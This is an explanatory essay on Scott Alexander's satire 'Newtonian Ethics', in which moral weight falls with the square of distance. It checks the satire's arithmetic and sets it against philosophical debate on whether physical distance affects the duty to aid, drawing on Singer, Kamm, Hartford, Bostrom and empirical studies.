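# Newtonian Ethics: Scott Alexander's Satire of Moral Obligation That Fades with Distance

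## What the essay says and whether its arithmetic works

*Newtonian Ethics* is a short satirical essay that Scott Alexander published on Slate Star Codex on 17 May 2013. Alexander pretends that morality is a form of gravity. Gravity follows an inverse-square law, so doubling the distance between two objects cuts the force between them to a quarter. In the essay, moral weight, meaning how much a person's interests count in deciding what someone ought to do, falls with distance in the same way. The theory is absurd, but Alexander shows that it fits ordinary behaviour rather well.

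Scott Alexander is the pen name of an American psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex from 2013 to 2020. The essay bears on whether moral obligation fades with distance, a question central to effective altruism. This movement uses evidence and reasoning to find how to help others most, and usually counts people equally wherever they live. Alexander names neither the movement nor the philosopher Peter Singer, who had criticised the same way of thinking four decades earlier. *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*, a page from Giving What We Can, which promotes giving to effective charities, credits Singer's article with inspiring the modern effective giving movement.

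Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, used the famine then killing people in East Bengal as an example. Keeping the nine million refugees alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and all donors together had given about £65 million. Singer argued that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Under a weaker version, which Singer thought sufficient for the Bengal case, we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. In the illustration that became famous as the drowning-child argument, someone walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning and ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter very little compared with a child's death. Singer concluded that people in rich countries ought to give the money they would spend on unneeded new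 clothes to famine relief, and that they do wrong if they keep it.

Singer wrote that it makes no moral difference whether the person in need is "a neighbor's child ten yards from me" or a stranger in Bengal ten thousand miles away. Singer defended this in only a paragraph, arguing that nearness may make us more likely to help but does not show that we ought to help the nearer person first. Any principle of impartiality or equality, Singer added, rules out discriminating against people merely because they are far away. Singer allowed one exception in practice, because we may know better what a neighbour needs and be better able to provide it. That could once have justified helping the local poor first, but Singer thought fast transport and relief workers on the spot had removed most of the difference. A *Study Guide* to the article makes the same point by moving the pond to another country.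 If you can save the drowning child by pressing a button, at some cost in money, surely you must press it.

### The rich man in the village

Alexander starts from a pun. People speak of the "gravity" of an offence, of "fallen" people, of sin as a "weight" on the soul and of moral "collapse", so perhaps morality and gravity are secretly one force, as electricity and magnetism turned out to be. Alexander is parodying arguments from common usage, and says so in a mock-enthusiastic aside. Francis Hutcheson made the comparison seriously in 1725, in *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue*, likening universal benevolence to gravitation because it "increases as the Distance is diminish'd". Hutcheson approved of this, arguing that equal attraction at all distances would end the planets' regular motion, and that human society likewise needs the stronger ties of friendship,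 acquaintance and neighbourhood. He meant largely social nearness and gave no formula.

Alexander's formula says that moral force falls with the square of the distance, and he illustrates it with a village of a hundred people somewhere in the Congo. Ninety-nine are starving and covered in infected sores. The hundredth has a two-storey house, three cars and a plasma television, lives ten metres from the nearest hovel, and refuses to give the others anything. This is "monstrous and abominable". If the same man lived in New York, ten thousand kilometres away, nobody would think him monstrous for ignoring the village, and a New Yorker who worried much about it would seem a little odd. Alexander calls this completely rational, since the man is so much farther away.

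The distances are close to Singer's ten yards and ten thousand miles, whether or not Alexander had them in mind. But moving the man changes more than the distance. In the village he is apparently the only person able to help, he sees the suffering daily, and the victims are his neighbours. In New York he is one of millions who could help. Singer argued that the number of other possible helpers doesn't affect the obligation either, but someone who disagrees could judge the two cases differently without giving any weight to distance.

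### The fit with overseas giving

Ten thousand kilometres is a million times ten metres, so each villager's moral weight falls by a factor of a million squared, or one trillion. A billion Africans at that distance therefore count for a billion trillionths, or one thousandth, of "a person at zero distance". Alexander reasons that the New Yorker is such a person, so she should care about Africa one thousandth as much as about herself.

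Alexander divides correctly but uses the wrong baseline. His factor of a trillion compares ten thousand kilometres with ten metres, the distance from the rich man's house to the nearest hovel. The baseline should be the distance at which the New Yorker counts her own interests. If *r*₀ is that baseline, then *N* people at distance *R* have a combined weight, relative to hers, of *N*(*r*₀/*R*)². The result therefore depends on the square of a distance that Alexander never justifies. Later in the essay, he puts the money in a person's pocket about one metre from the brain, and using one metre here cuts the result a hundredfold.

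| Distance at which one's own weight is set | Weight of a billion Africans relative to oneself | Predicted giving from an income of $35,242 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1/1,000 | $35.24 |
| 1 m | 1/100,000 | $0.35 |
| 0 m | 0 | $0 |

At a distance of exactly zero, the formula divides by zero and the self becomes infinitely important. One commenter suggested that gravitation applies only at distances above zero, so the theory could cover only what we owe to others. Another, Alejandro, replied that people are extended bodies, like planets, and the field inside a planet is nowhere infinite. This is correct physics and gives a finite answer, but the result then depends on the person's size, which is well under ten metres. Alexander answered that at those distances "quantum effects take over".

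The essay then offers an experimental confirmation. A 2005 article put private American giving overseas at $10.7 billion a year. Divided among the 281,421,906 people in the 2000 census, that is $38.02 each, which Alexander gives as 0.107% of the average income of $35,242 (0.108% is closer). The theory predicted 0.1%. Alexander reports a margin of error of "only about twenty four cents" and remarks that the social sciences never achieve such precision. But 0.1% of $35,242 is $35.24, so the gap is $2.78, or about 8% of the prediction. The twenty-four cents may come from the cents in $35.24. The slip could be deliberate, since the passage makes fun of spurious precision, but nothing in the essay indicates that it is.

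The inputs are so easy to choose that an error of 8% is not remarkable. The prediction is about Africa, but the $10.7 billion went overseas generally. The population figure is five years older than the article, and a larger, more recent one would bring actual giving per head closer to the prediction. Estimates of the giving also differ enormously. The Hudson Institute's *Index of Global Philanthropy 2007* (2007) put American private giving to the developing world in 2005 at no less than $95 billion, counting volunteer time, goods and expertise as well as money. By the essay's method that is about $338 a head, almost ten times what the law predicts. Giving USA's *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* lists $33.02 billion for international affairs, three times Alexander's figure in cash terms. However, population, incomes and prices have all risen since 2005, and the two counts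 need not cover the same gifts.

A defender of the law could make it fit even the $95 billion figure. In the essay's next example, about a beggar, Alexander assumes that a dollar is worth ten times as much to a poor person as to a well-off one. Applying that multiplier to Africa raises predicted giving to 1% of income, or $352, which is within 5% of the Hudson figure. But a good match is easy to find when one can choose between two estimates of giving and decide whether to apply the factor of ten.

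The law looks realistic only because Alexander applies it to one distant continent. It gives much less realistic results for people closer to home, whom his calculation leaves out. Suppose New York's eight million or so residents live on average ten kilometres from the woman in the example. Ten kilometres is a thousand times ten metres, so each resident counts for a millionth of her, and together they count for eight times as much as she does. If she divided her income by moral weight, as the overseas calculation assumes, she would keep about a ninth of it and give nearly all the rest to other New Yorkers.

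### How far to stand from a beggar

The last example calculates how far from a beggar one must walk to be free of guilt. The money is one metre from its owner's brain and, if the owner passes right by, one metre from the beggar too. The distances cancel, so the beggar, who needs the dollar ten times as much, has a claim ten times as strong. At two metres the claim is 2.5 times as strong as the owner's, and at three metres 1.1 times. At four metres it is only 0.625 times as strong, and the owner may keep the dollar with what Alexander calls "a comfortable margin of safety".

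These figures are correct. The two claims are equal at √10 metres, or about 3.16 metres. If the money lies *d* metres from its owner and the beggar values it *k* times as much, the safe distance is *d*√*k*. With the money one metre from its owner, a beggar who valued it a hundred times as much would oblige people to stay ten metres away. Alexander consults a table of minimum pavement widths and concludes that on a pavement at least four metres wide it is "borderline acceptable (ignoring air resistance)" to move to the far edge, and that on anything narrower one must cross the street.

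A commenter called Army1987 suggested an easier way out, carrying the wallet in a breast pocket. Under the formula, keeping the money thirty centimetres from the brain shrinks the safe distance to about 95 centimetres, so its owner can pass that close with a clear conscience. The commenter also observed that short people should be stingier, and Alexander added that this explains dwarves and leprechauns.

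The beggar calculation gives the whole dollar to whoever has the stronger claim, whereas the African one has the New Yorker divide her income in proportion to everyone's weight, regardless of need. Under the beggar rule, the predicted donation to the Congo would be zero, because each villager's claim on a given dollar would be far weaker than her own. If the passer-by followed the overseas rule, with need included, the beggar at one metre would get ten elevenths of each dollar. Another commenter, Evan Guiney, pointed to a related gap by asking what plays the part of mass, since Newton's force depends on the product of two masses as well as on distance. Guiney suggested the giver's wealth multiplied by the recipient's suffering. Alexander's tenfold multiplier for need partly fills this role, but he applies it only to the beggar.

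A commenter named Alex questioned the exponent. Gravity follows an inverse square law because its influence spreads over the surface of a sphere. Alex argued that because people live on a two-dimensional surface, moral force should fall in inverse proportion to distance, but proposed using data to choose between the two rules. Under Alex's rule, each African would count for a millionth as much as the New Yorker instead of a trillionth, and a billion Africans would outweigh her a thousand to one.

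### Describing behaviour and justifying it

Alexander ends by claiming that inverse-square calculations "correctly predict most people's moral actions" and that without them "our everyday moral reasoning would be ridiculous indeed". The joke depends on two meanings of "law", which in physics describes what bodies do and in morality prescribes what people ought to do, even if they don't do it. Alexander takes a rule that roughly describes how people behave and presents it as the reason they are right to behave that way. Hardly any reader will accept that a duty to a beggar ends between the third and fourth metre of pavement. A reader who rejects the law then has to ask what else could excuse the behaviour it describes.

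Singer kept the same two questions separate. Singer considered the objection that people do not ordinarily judge as the drowning-child argument requires, and replied that how they judge "has nothing to do with the validity of my conclusion". Singer also considered why most societies treat famine relief as optional charity. A society needs its members not to kill or rob one another, but it can get by if they ignore foreigners. Singer wrote that this might explain the attitude but does not justify it. The *Study Guide* makes a similar distinction about distance. A child drowning in front of us is hard to ignore and distant suffering is easy to overlook, so someone who ignores the nearby child may be more blameworthy, but the reasons for saving a distant child are equally strong.

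The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Moral Distance*, writes without irony that "Morality operates like gravity". McGinn means this as a description of our attitudes and calls their justification debatable, though *Moral Distance* goes on to defend them up to a point. We would think someone insane if she cared most about alien creatures in the far future and least about family and friends, but it is hard to see how we could prove her irrational. McGinn argues that it is equally hard to prove us irrational for caring in the usual order. Besides, a wholly impartial outlook may be psychologically impossible, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. This is a fair defence of loving one's children more than strangers, but it does little to support Alexander's law, because McGinn suspects that physical closeness merely accompanies closeness of relationship, which is what matters. Doug S.,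 a commenter on Slate Star Codex, wrote that social distance "doesn't necessarily equal physical distance". On physical distance alone, Singer (2004), in *Outsiders*, knew of nobody who had disputed the claim about ten yards and ten thousand miles.

The satire therefore proves less than it may seem to, because showing that one justification is ridiculous does not show that there are no others. Alexander asserts that there are none, without arguing for it, when he writes that most moral behaviour makes "no sense except under these assumptions". A reader who thinks that special ties or doubts about foreign aid excuse the New Yorker can enjoy the essay and still behave the same way. Some people also don't behave as the law predicts. A commenter called Mary usually passed beggars by, suspecting that they would spend the money on drugs, and sent donations overseas.

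### The infinite universe

One of Alexander's comments complicates the reading of the essay as pure satire. When a reader joked that the theory would explain why nobody gives moral consideration to parallel universes, Alexander replied that this was "kind of where this came from". Luke had been discussing what happens to ethics if the universe is infinite and contains infinite happiness and suffering, so that nothing we do affects the total. Alexander had suggested that one solution might be to make moral relevance decrease with distance. The commenter komponisto, who had disliked the essay as one more utilitarian argument for dropping everything to relieve famine, asked in surprise, "Oh, so you meant it seriously and not as a satirical critique?" Alexander did not answer in the thread. His comment supports only the weaker claim that the idea began as a possible solution to a technical problem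 and became a joke about charity.

*Infinite Ethics* (Bostrom 2011) examines this real problem for theories that judge actions by the total value in the world. If the world contains infinitely many good things and infinitely many bad ones, none of them vanishingly small, both totals are infinite, and adding or removing a finite amount leaves them unchanged. Under these theories, preventing a genocide is then morally equal to causing one. Bostrom calls this infinitarian paralysis and notes that current cosmology makes an infinite universe quite likely.

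Two years before Alexander's essay, Bostrom considered weights that fall with distance as a way to avoid infinite totals, and rejected them. The weights would have to shrink with distance in both time and space. Against shrinking them over space, Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote that nobody thinks we may care less about the effects of our acts "at some rate n percent per yard". Such weights also can't guarantee a finite total, because for any rate at which they shrink, one can describe a world where value grows faster with distance.

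Russell (2022), in *Problems for Impartiality*, is more sympathetic to such discounting, mostly as applied to the future. In one of Russell's cases, a dangerous substance threatens two planets. Burying it would spare one planet, chosen at random, but the suffering on the other would start later and last twice as many generations. Whatever happens, the same number of people suffer whether or not it is buried, so if everyone counts equally there is no reason to bury it. Yet with suitable probabilities, and no limit on how long the danger might last, burying it lowers the risk for every person who will ever live on either planet. Counting everyone equally therefore conflicts with the plausible rule that an option is better if it gives everybody better prospects. Russell concludes only that the view that remote people matter less deserves more respect than it usually gets.

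Even if some discount is defensible, an inverse-square one would not solve Alexander's problem. Suppose people are spread evenly through infinite space, with ρ of them in each unit of volume, and divide the space around an observer into thin shells of equal thickness. A shell at distance *r* has an area of 4π*r*², so a shell twice as far out holds four times as many people. Under the inverse-square law each of them counts a quarter as much, so every shell adds the same amount. If someone at distance *r*₀ counts as much as the observer, the total from there out to distance *R* is 4πρ*r*₀²(*R* − *r*₀), which grows without limit as *R* does. Olbers' paradox rests on the same calculation. Starlight also follows an inverse-square law, so in an endless, unchanging universe evenly filled with stars, the night sky ought to be bright.

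To keep the total finite, moral weight must fall faster than the number of people rises. If it falls as 1/*r*ᵖ, each shell adds an amount proportional to *r*²⁻ᵖ, and the total is finite only if *p* is greater than 3, in which case it equals 4πρ*r*₀³/(*p* − 3). At exactly 3, the total grows without limit, as a logarithm. Parfit's fixed percentage per yard would also keep the total finite in a universe of even density, since exponential decay eventually falls faster than any power of distance.

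A steeper law, however, would no longer match American charity. With *p* at 3 and the essay's ten-metre baseline, a billion Africans would together count for one billionth of a New Yorker, and predicted giving would fall from $35.24 a year to less than a hundredth of a cent. With *p* at 4, predicted giving would return to $35.24 only if the New Yorker treated everyone within ten kilometres as being at zero distance, like herself.

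## Does physical distance itself change what we owe?

Singer held in his drowning-child argument that moral weight does not fall with distance. Philosophers who have tested this claim look for pairs of cases that differ only in distance, since the cases people ordinarily compare, like Alexander's village and New York, differ in several ways.

The philosopher Frances Kamm gives such a pair in *Intricate Ethics* (2007), which defends the moral importance of proximity. In Near Alone, a visitor to a foreign country walks past a pond and sees many children drowning. Nobody else sees them, and the visitor can save one by putting $500 into a machine that will scoop the child out. In Far Alone, the visitor alone knows that many children are drowning in a distant part of the country, and putting $500 into a machine will again save one. In both cases the children are foreigners, and the price, the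 certainty of success and the number of possible helpers are the same.

*Singer vs Kamm on Distance*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, breaks the dispute into three claims:

1. Many people judge, on reflection, that keeping the money is worse in Near Alone than in Far Alone.
2. The difference in distance explains why they judge the cases differently.
3. Distance is morally irrelevant.

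Together these imply that people can be convinced of a moral difference that doesn't exist, which would support Singer's view that our moral thinking needs revising. Kamm agrees that people judge the cases differently because of distance, but thinks distance is morally relevant. Peter Unger, who developed Singer's argument in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), agrees with Singer that distance is irrelevant, but thinks something other than distance produces the judgements.

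### Conspicuous need

*Fellow Strangers* (Hartford, 2021) describes Unger's best-known case, in which the driver of a vintage car finds a wounded man at a remote crossroads, and helping him will ruin the upholstery. Most of us think the driver must help, yet we feel free to ignore a charity appeal even when a donation smaller than the repair bill would save a life. Unger's main explanation is that the wounded man's need is conspicuous. Another is a sense of futility, because a donation seems to make little difference to an enormous problem, while helping the wounded man seems to solve the whole problem. Unger argues that neither should affect our duty, since a life is no less worth saving when the danger to it is less striking.

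Unger also offers a case in which need is near but not conspicuous. A holidaymaker arrives at a bungalow and finds a local charity's plea for money to save dying children, some next door. Unger thinks we do not judge it wrong to ignore the plea. Hartford and the philosopher Fiona Woollard expect people to judge this holidaymaker more harshly than someone in a distant country who ignored it, so the case does little to settle whether distance matters.

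Kamm concedes that the children's need is not equally conspicuous in her original pair of cases, and then considers versions in which it is. She concludes that nearness, rather than conspicuousness, still produces the sense of a strong obligation.

### A reason from the agent's own perspective

Kamm does not think intuitions about cases are enough. Her account of why distance should matter begins with what she calls an agent-centred prerogative, a permission to give our own interests and projects more weight than they would have from an impartial standpoint. As the University of Southampton's *Charity Obligations* puts it, what is close to a human being "looms larger" than what is far away. Kamm suggests that people who live by this perspective may also acquire a duty from it, to take care of what is associated with them, including "the area near her means". An agent's means are whatever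 she can use to help, such as the $500.

The suggestion has some appeal, because someone who lives from her own point of view when it benefits her can hardly abandon it when it becomes a burden. But a permission to favour my own projects does not obviously make me responsible for the ground around me, or for a stranger on it. Kamm introduces the duty with the word "possibly", and *Singer vs Kamm on Distance* finds nothing in the book that comes closer to a theory. Woollard (2008), in *Intricate Ethics and Inviolability*, admires Kamm's handling of cases but regrets that she spends less time justifying her principles, which many readers would consider the most important step. The duty is also conditional, since on this reasoning someone who gave up the permission and counted everybody's interests equally would owe nothing extra to people nearby.

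### Nearness without a rate of decline

Kamm's view and Alexander's law both give distance a moral role, but in different ways. Kamm distinguishes the claim that some kind or degree of proximity matters from the claim that every difference in distance matters, and she argues that proximity "can alter our obligation to aid". Her reason concerns the area near an agent or the agent's means, so it supports a stronger duty within some region, but not a stronger duty to a stranger five thousand kilometres away than to one ten thousand kilometres away.

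Kamm proposes no rate at which obligation weakens with distance, but under the inverse-square law the nearer of those two strangers counts four times as much. A child ten metres away counts a hundred million times as much as one a hundred kilometres away.

Kamm's 2004 chapter *The new problem of distance in morality* starts from the usual question, which is only whether we owe more to a near stranger than to a far one, other things being equal. As Woollard explains, Kamm thinks our intuitions also respond to where the threat is, and to where the agent's and the victim's means of stopping it are. If a fire starts beside me and will eventually reach a distant village, I may have a strong duty to put it out even though everyone it threatens is far away. A formula that contains only the distance to the victim would not account for this duty.

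According to a review of *Intricate Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kamm also argues from these further cases that anyone who denies that distance matters must reject a range of common intuitions about nearby threats and nearby means of rescue. That makes Singer's position harder to accept, though Singer was already prepared to overturn common intuitions.

Igneski (2001), in *Distance, Determinacy and the Duty to Aid*, replied to Kamm that determinacy distinguishes the urgent cases. In the pond case we must do one particular act, whereas a general duty to help the poor lets us choose whom to help, when and how. This explains well why a drowning child differs from a charity appeal, but it doesn't distinguish Near Alone from Far Alone, because both require the same payment into the same kind of machine. Anyone who accepts Igneski's explanation should therefore find the two duties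 equally strong, as Singer would.

### Whether anyone holds the view

Kamm clearly believes that distance matters in itself, so Alexander's essay does not attack a view that nobody holds. Singer's remark in 2004 that he knew of nobody who disputed his claim that distance doesn't matter in itself gives the straw man objection some support. But the remark appeared in the same book as a chapter by Kamm, and Igneski had published a reply to her in November 2001.

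Singer was still nearly right. A review of that book, *The Ethics of Assistance*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that Kamm is the only one of its twelve contributors concerned with purely physical distance. Most of Singer's critics had defended special obligations to family, friends, neighbours and fellow citizens. A few philosophers come closer to Kamm. Hartford reports that Soran Reader counts physical presence as one kind of connection that creates an obligation. In a later book, Woollard argues that we must help when we are personally involved in a crisis, and that proximity is enough to involve us.

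None of them proposes a law of moral gravity. *Non-Homogenous Moral Space* (Boltuc, 2013), published in the same year as Alexander's essay, comes closest in its imagery. It seriously compares moral ties to magnetic fields that bend obligations around particular people. Boltuc's term "propinquity" covers nearness in space, time and society, but the argument is mostly about friends and relatives, and Boltuc gives no formula relating obligation to physical distance.

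The essay exaggerates a minority view if it is read as a reply to moral philosophers. But Alexander is satirising ordinary behaviour, and people can act on a principle they would never defend. Hartford thinks physical distance shapes most people's sense of obligation, "often unthinkingly", though whether it does is a question for psychologists.

### Separating distance from its companions

In experiments published in 2013, Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann examined whether physical distance itself affects how obliged people feel to help. Earlier studies had found that people feel more obliged to help those nearby, but other factors had varied along with distance. Three of the 2013 experiments dealt with different factors of this kind.

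One experiment used Kamm's own cases. People seemed to feel slightly more obliged in Near Alone than in Far Alone, but the cause was what Nagel and Waldmann call informational directness, or how directly the victim's suffering reaches the agent. Kamm's wording includes this difference, since the visitor sees the children in Near Alone but only knows about them in Far Alone. When the experimenters held directness constant, distance had no effect on ratings of obligation, even though the study had considerable statistical power. In another experiment, an apparent effect of distance was due to whether the helper and the victim belonged to the same group.

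The third concerned the ability to help, and the slides for *Singer vs Kamm on Distance* describe its design. Victor is talking to a notorious thief who is about to take his money. Two distant acquaintances, Pete and Adam, have recognised the thief, but one is right next to Victor and the other is on the far side of a crowded public place. Participants rated how strongly each was obliged to warn Victor. In one version, the men can warn him only by walking over, so the nearer man can help more easily. In the other, Victor and the thief are in a private area that neither man can enter, and the men can warn him only by text message. Both have a phone and Victor's number, so they are equally able to help. Comparing the versions, Nagel and Waldmann concluded that the apparent effect of distance came from the nearer man's greater ability to help.

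These results count against Kamm more than against Singer. Kamm's evidence that distance matters is that her cases feel different, so she needs distance to explain that difference. She could reply that she relies on her own considered judgements, which she expressly prefers to surveys. But she also treats people's responses to cases as data from which to extract moral principles, so she would have to explain why distance affects her responses but not theirs.

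If people never gave weight to distance as such, Singer was wrong to attribute that mistake to them, but his claim that distance is irrelevant could still be true. A more serious problem for Singer is that some of the factors Nagel and Waldmann identified are not obviously irrelevant. Singer himself accepts that being better able to help is a good reason to be the one who helps.

The experiments also weaken Alexander's description of ordinary morality. If the findings hold generally, people who condemn the rich man in the village and excuse the New Yorker are responding to what usually accompanies distance rather than to distance itself. But the text-message study compared the two sides of a public place, not two continents, and Nagel and Waldmann accept that later work could find an effect of distance. In another 2013 paper, *Spatial distance, availability of means, and moral obligation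 judgments*, they report that people's sense of obligation can rise when the agent's means are close to the victim. That leaves some room for Kamm's idea that several distances matter, but the paper studies location together with how effectively the agent can help.

### More blame for the same wrong

Hartford takes a position between Singer's and Kamm's. It develops the *Study Guide*'s point that distance may affect blame without affecting duty. We already accept that someone can do wrong without deserving blame whenever we excuse a wrongdoer. Hartford adopts the view that people deserve blame when their conduct shows too little concern for others, and that the concern we can expect depends on our relationship to one another. Distant strangers can expect little from us beyond not harming them. An encounter raises what they can expect, even when the stakes are trivial. If I let a library door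 slam in the face of the person behind me, she may reasonably resent it, although a moment earlier she could have expected almost nothing of me.

Hartford tests the idea with the case of Tomas, who retires from Norway to a mansion in a very poor part of South East Asia. He imports delicacies from Europe and does nothing for the people around him, who are dying of malnutrition and infection. When his friends are shocked, Tomas answers that they ignore the same suffering from Oslo and are no better. If distance is irrelevant, he seems to be right. Hartford replies that Tomas may do no greater wrong than his friends and still be more blameworthy, because he remains indifferent to sights that would move almost anyone.

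Tomas closely resembles Alexander's rich man. A reader who accepts Hartford's distinction can call the rich man monstrous and the New Yorker ordinary without concluding that the New Yorker owes the villagers any less.

The distinction also helps with an awkward case for Singer. Someone hurries past a drowning person to reach a meeting, where he will earn $1,000 that he will use to save ten distant lives. The choice seems repellent. Hartford imagines the same choice made in anguish by someone who wants to save everyone, and suggests that we are now less certain it is wrong. If so, part of what repelled us in the first case was the man's coldness. This argument relies on Hartford's sense of how readers will respond, and a reader who still condemns the anguished choice will think that nearness affects the duty as well.

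Hartford accepts an uncomfortable consequence of her view, which is that people who go towards suffering and help imperfectly may attract more blame than people who keep away. The photographer Kevin Carter drew public fury for not doing more to help a starving child he photographed in Sudan in 1993, although the picture probably did more than anything else to publicize the famine.

Even for blame, physical distance matters only indirectly, by affecting whether we encounter people and see their need. A video call can let us do both to some extent from ten thousand kilometres away.

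### Generosity and closeness

Psychologists have measured a discount function for social distance, a formula giving a person's weight at each distance. Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin (2006), in *Social Discounting*, asked students to imagine a list of the hundred people closest to them, ranked from the closest to a mere acquaintance. The students then made hypothetical choices between money for themselves and $75 for the person at a given rank. The amount *v* they would give up for the person at rank *N* fitted the formula *v* = *V*/(1 + *kN*), where *V* is the formula's value at rank zero and *k* sets how quickly generosity falls. The fitted *k* was about 0.05.

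The table compares this curve with an inverse-square fall, using a *k* of exactly 0.05 and setting both to 100% for the closest person.

| Rank in closeness | Jones and Rachlin's formula | Inverse-square fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 95% | 25% |
| 10 | 70% | 1% |
| 100 | 18% | 0.01% |

By the hundredth person, generosity falls to a little over a sixth of its starting level, while an inverse-square law would cut it to a ten-thousandth. The measured curve is much gentler throughout, and even at high ranks, doubling *N* at most halves the amount.

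The comparison does not measure Alexander's law directly, because the law relates obligation to physical distance, not generosity to social rank. The students reported what they would give up, not what they thought they owed, and someone may give a stranger nothing while believing that she ought to give something. The closest person on a student's list may also live abroad while the hundredth lives next door, and the hundredth person isn't necessarily ten times as remote as the tenth. The choices also did not involve serious need, which creates the duty in Singer's pond and Kamm's cases. A student who would give up very little so that an acquaintance could have $75 might give up far more to save that acquaintance from drowning.

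## How effective altruists argue against giving distant people less weight

In March 2025, twelve years after *Newtonian Ethics*, Alexander argued seriously for what the satire implies in *More Drowning Children*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the successor to Slate Star Codex. Alexander supports effective altruism, and the essay defends Singer's drowning-child argument against people who look for a difference between the child in the pond and people dying of easily cured diseases in Africa. The first difference he considers is distance.

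### Rescues by robot and by video

Alexander imagines a surgeon operating on a patient in China through a telepresence robot when a medical student watching the operation starts to choke. The patient is unconscious and nobody else is in the room. The robot can perform the Heimlich manoeuvre, but readjusting it afterwards will take five minutes and make the surgeon late for lunch. Alexander thinks the surgeon obviously has to save the student.

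Someone might reply that the robot effectively puts the surgeon in China, so Alexander tries a case without a robot. The Dublin–New York portal is an art installation that lets people in the two cities see each other, and Alexander supposes that they can also talk. At three in the morning, a lone visitor in New York is chatting with two Dubliners when one of them starts choking. The other doesn't know the Heimlich manoeuvre. The visitor could explain it, but it is cold and she wants to go home. Alexander again thinks she clearly should help, even from 3,000 miles away. Under the inverse-square law of his 2013 satire, the choking Dubliner would have less than a two-hundred-billionth of the moral weight of someone choking ten metres away, so the visitor could leave.

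The cases refute that law, but they do less to undermine Kamm's defence of proximity. A late lunch and a few cold minutes are such small sacrifices that even a much weaker duty to aid would outweigh them. To show that distance makes no difference, Alexander would need to compare a distant rescue demanding enough to make people hesitate with the same rescue in the next room. Kamm also counts the location of the agent's means, and the surgeon's robot is beside the student. The portal case is harder for Kamm to explain, because only the visitor's image and voice are in Dublin.

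A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten objected that robots and portals are themselves forms of closeness, because they let people see an emergency and step in as quickly as if they were there. That is plausible as an account of our reactions, but it implies that physical distance itself doesn't matter. If a screen can make Dublin close, then what matters is being able to see the need and meet it.

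Alexander also considers whether the duty depends on being the only person who can help. In his example, a caterer at a convention of 1,000 sociopathic jerks sees a child drowning in a lake. The delegates see the child too, but they have already agreed in a poll that they wouldn't help. Alexander says they might as well be furniture. The New Yorker in the 2013 essay can likewise point to millions of other possible donors, but if she knows that most of them will give nothing, their existence doesn't excuse her any more than the delegates' presence excuses the caterer.

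### Touching a problem

A rival explanation is that people acquire a duty by becoming involved. Jai, a blogger, describes this idea in *The Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics* (2015), named after the interpretation of quantum mechanics in which observing a particle changes it. On this view, anyone who notices or interacts with a problem can be blamed for not doing more, even if they made it slightly better. Jai rejects the view but thinks it is popular. In 2012, for example, the marketing firm BBH Labs gave 13 homeless volunteers in Austin mobile wifi hotspots to offer to festival visitors, and paid them $20 a day plus whatever the visitors donated. Critics attacked the firm, but not the many people who did nothing for the homeless. Jai suggests that the drowning child has a claim on us because we have noticed her, while we have not noticed children thousands of miles away.

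This account covers the robot and portal cases. Alexander, who calls this "touching" a problem, thinks it explains about half of our reactions. To show what it misses, he imagines a cabin downstream of a vast, semi-magical city, where a drowning child floats past about once an hour. Someone who lives there and doesn't rescue every child seems much less monstrous than someone who ignores the only drowning child she ever meets, though both have touched the problem.

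Alexander then supposes that your house burns down and you have to live in the cabin for a few months. You rescue one child a day, which raises each child's chance of survival from zero to one in 24. Five years after moving home, you see a child drowning in the local river. This rescue would cost you ten times as much as any earlier one. Alexander expects most people to forgive you for ignoring the 37th child at the cabin but not for ignoring this one. He suggests that a first rescue brings pride and admiration, which have worn off by the 37th, so someone who refuses even the first seems to have no moral sense.

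Alexander accepts both explanations as descriptions of how we judge, but he thinks it would be "a gigantic error" to adopt them as moral rules, because they are rules for looking good to other people. Suppose the cabin's owner can spend $525 either to move it out of earshot of the screams or to cure a distant acquaintance's disease. Moving the cabin saves nobody, but someone who believed that touching a problem creates the duty to help would move it. The pedestrian in the 2013 essay similarly crosses the street to escape a beggar's moral pull.

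Alice and Bob resemble the New Yorker and the rich man in the village. Each earns $200,000 a year. Alice lives in a rich American town with no poor people nearby. Bob lives in Zimbabwe, where his housekeeper and school friends are dying of easily cured diseases, and he saves only his closest friend. Alice would do even less in Bob's place. Alexander asks which of them should get the last spot in Heaven, and expects us to find it hard to choose Alice.

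The example shows that Bob may be the better person, but not that Alice owes as much as he does. A person can be lucky enough to have few duties and still have a worse character than someone who fails to meet many. The example doesn't undermine Hartford's account of blame either, because that account depends on the indifference people actually show, while Alexander asks how they would behave in each other's circumstances.

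### A coalition to save everyone

Alexander bases his own theory on the philosopher John Rawls's "original position", in which people choose rules for living together without knowing who they will be. In Alexander's version, angelic beings make a deal before they are born as humans. They would agree to save drowning children, since anyone in such an emergency is as likely to be the child, who could die, as the rescuer, who is only inconvenienced. For the same reason, they would agree that rich people should give a small part of their income to save poor people from easily cured diseases. Because any of them might turn out to be Bob, they would insure themselves by having everyone pay the same modest amount into a common fund. The payments would be enough to end desperate poverty, but small enough that people born rich would not be too tempted to break the deal.

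Because a fund cannot pull a child out of a pond, in an emergency the coalition would appoint whoever was close enough, as a police force sends the nearest officer to a crime. Ideally, it would pay the rescuer for the trouble. Nearness is used only to decide who acts and has no bearing on who is worth saving.

On this account, nearness has no moral weight of its own. Any other way of finding a rescuer quickly would serve as well, and in the operating theatre in China the right person is a surgeon on another continent. But Alexander gives nearness more practical importance than Singer does. He says the coalition isn't meeting its obligations. The common fund doesn't exist, and only the rule about saving people close to us still works, because we admire those who follow it and condemn those who don't. He thinks we should follow the rule partly because it does good even without the fund, and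 partly because we expect others to save our own children and would be free-riding if we refused to save theirs. Giving as if the fund existed is, in his view, "virtuous, but not obligatory". Alexander thus starts by counting everyone equally and ends with a duty to save the child in the pond but only a recommendation to help the distant poor, which is the distinction Singer's article attacked.

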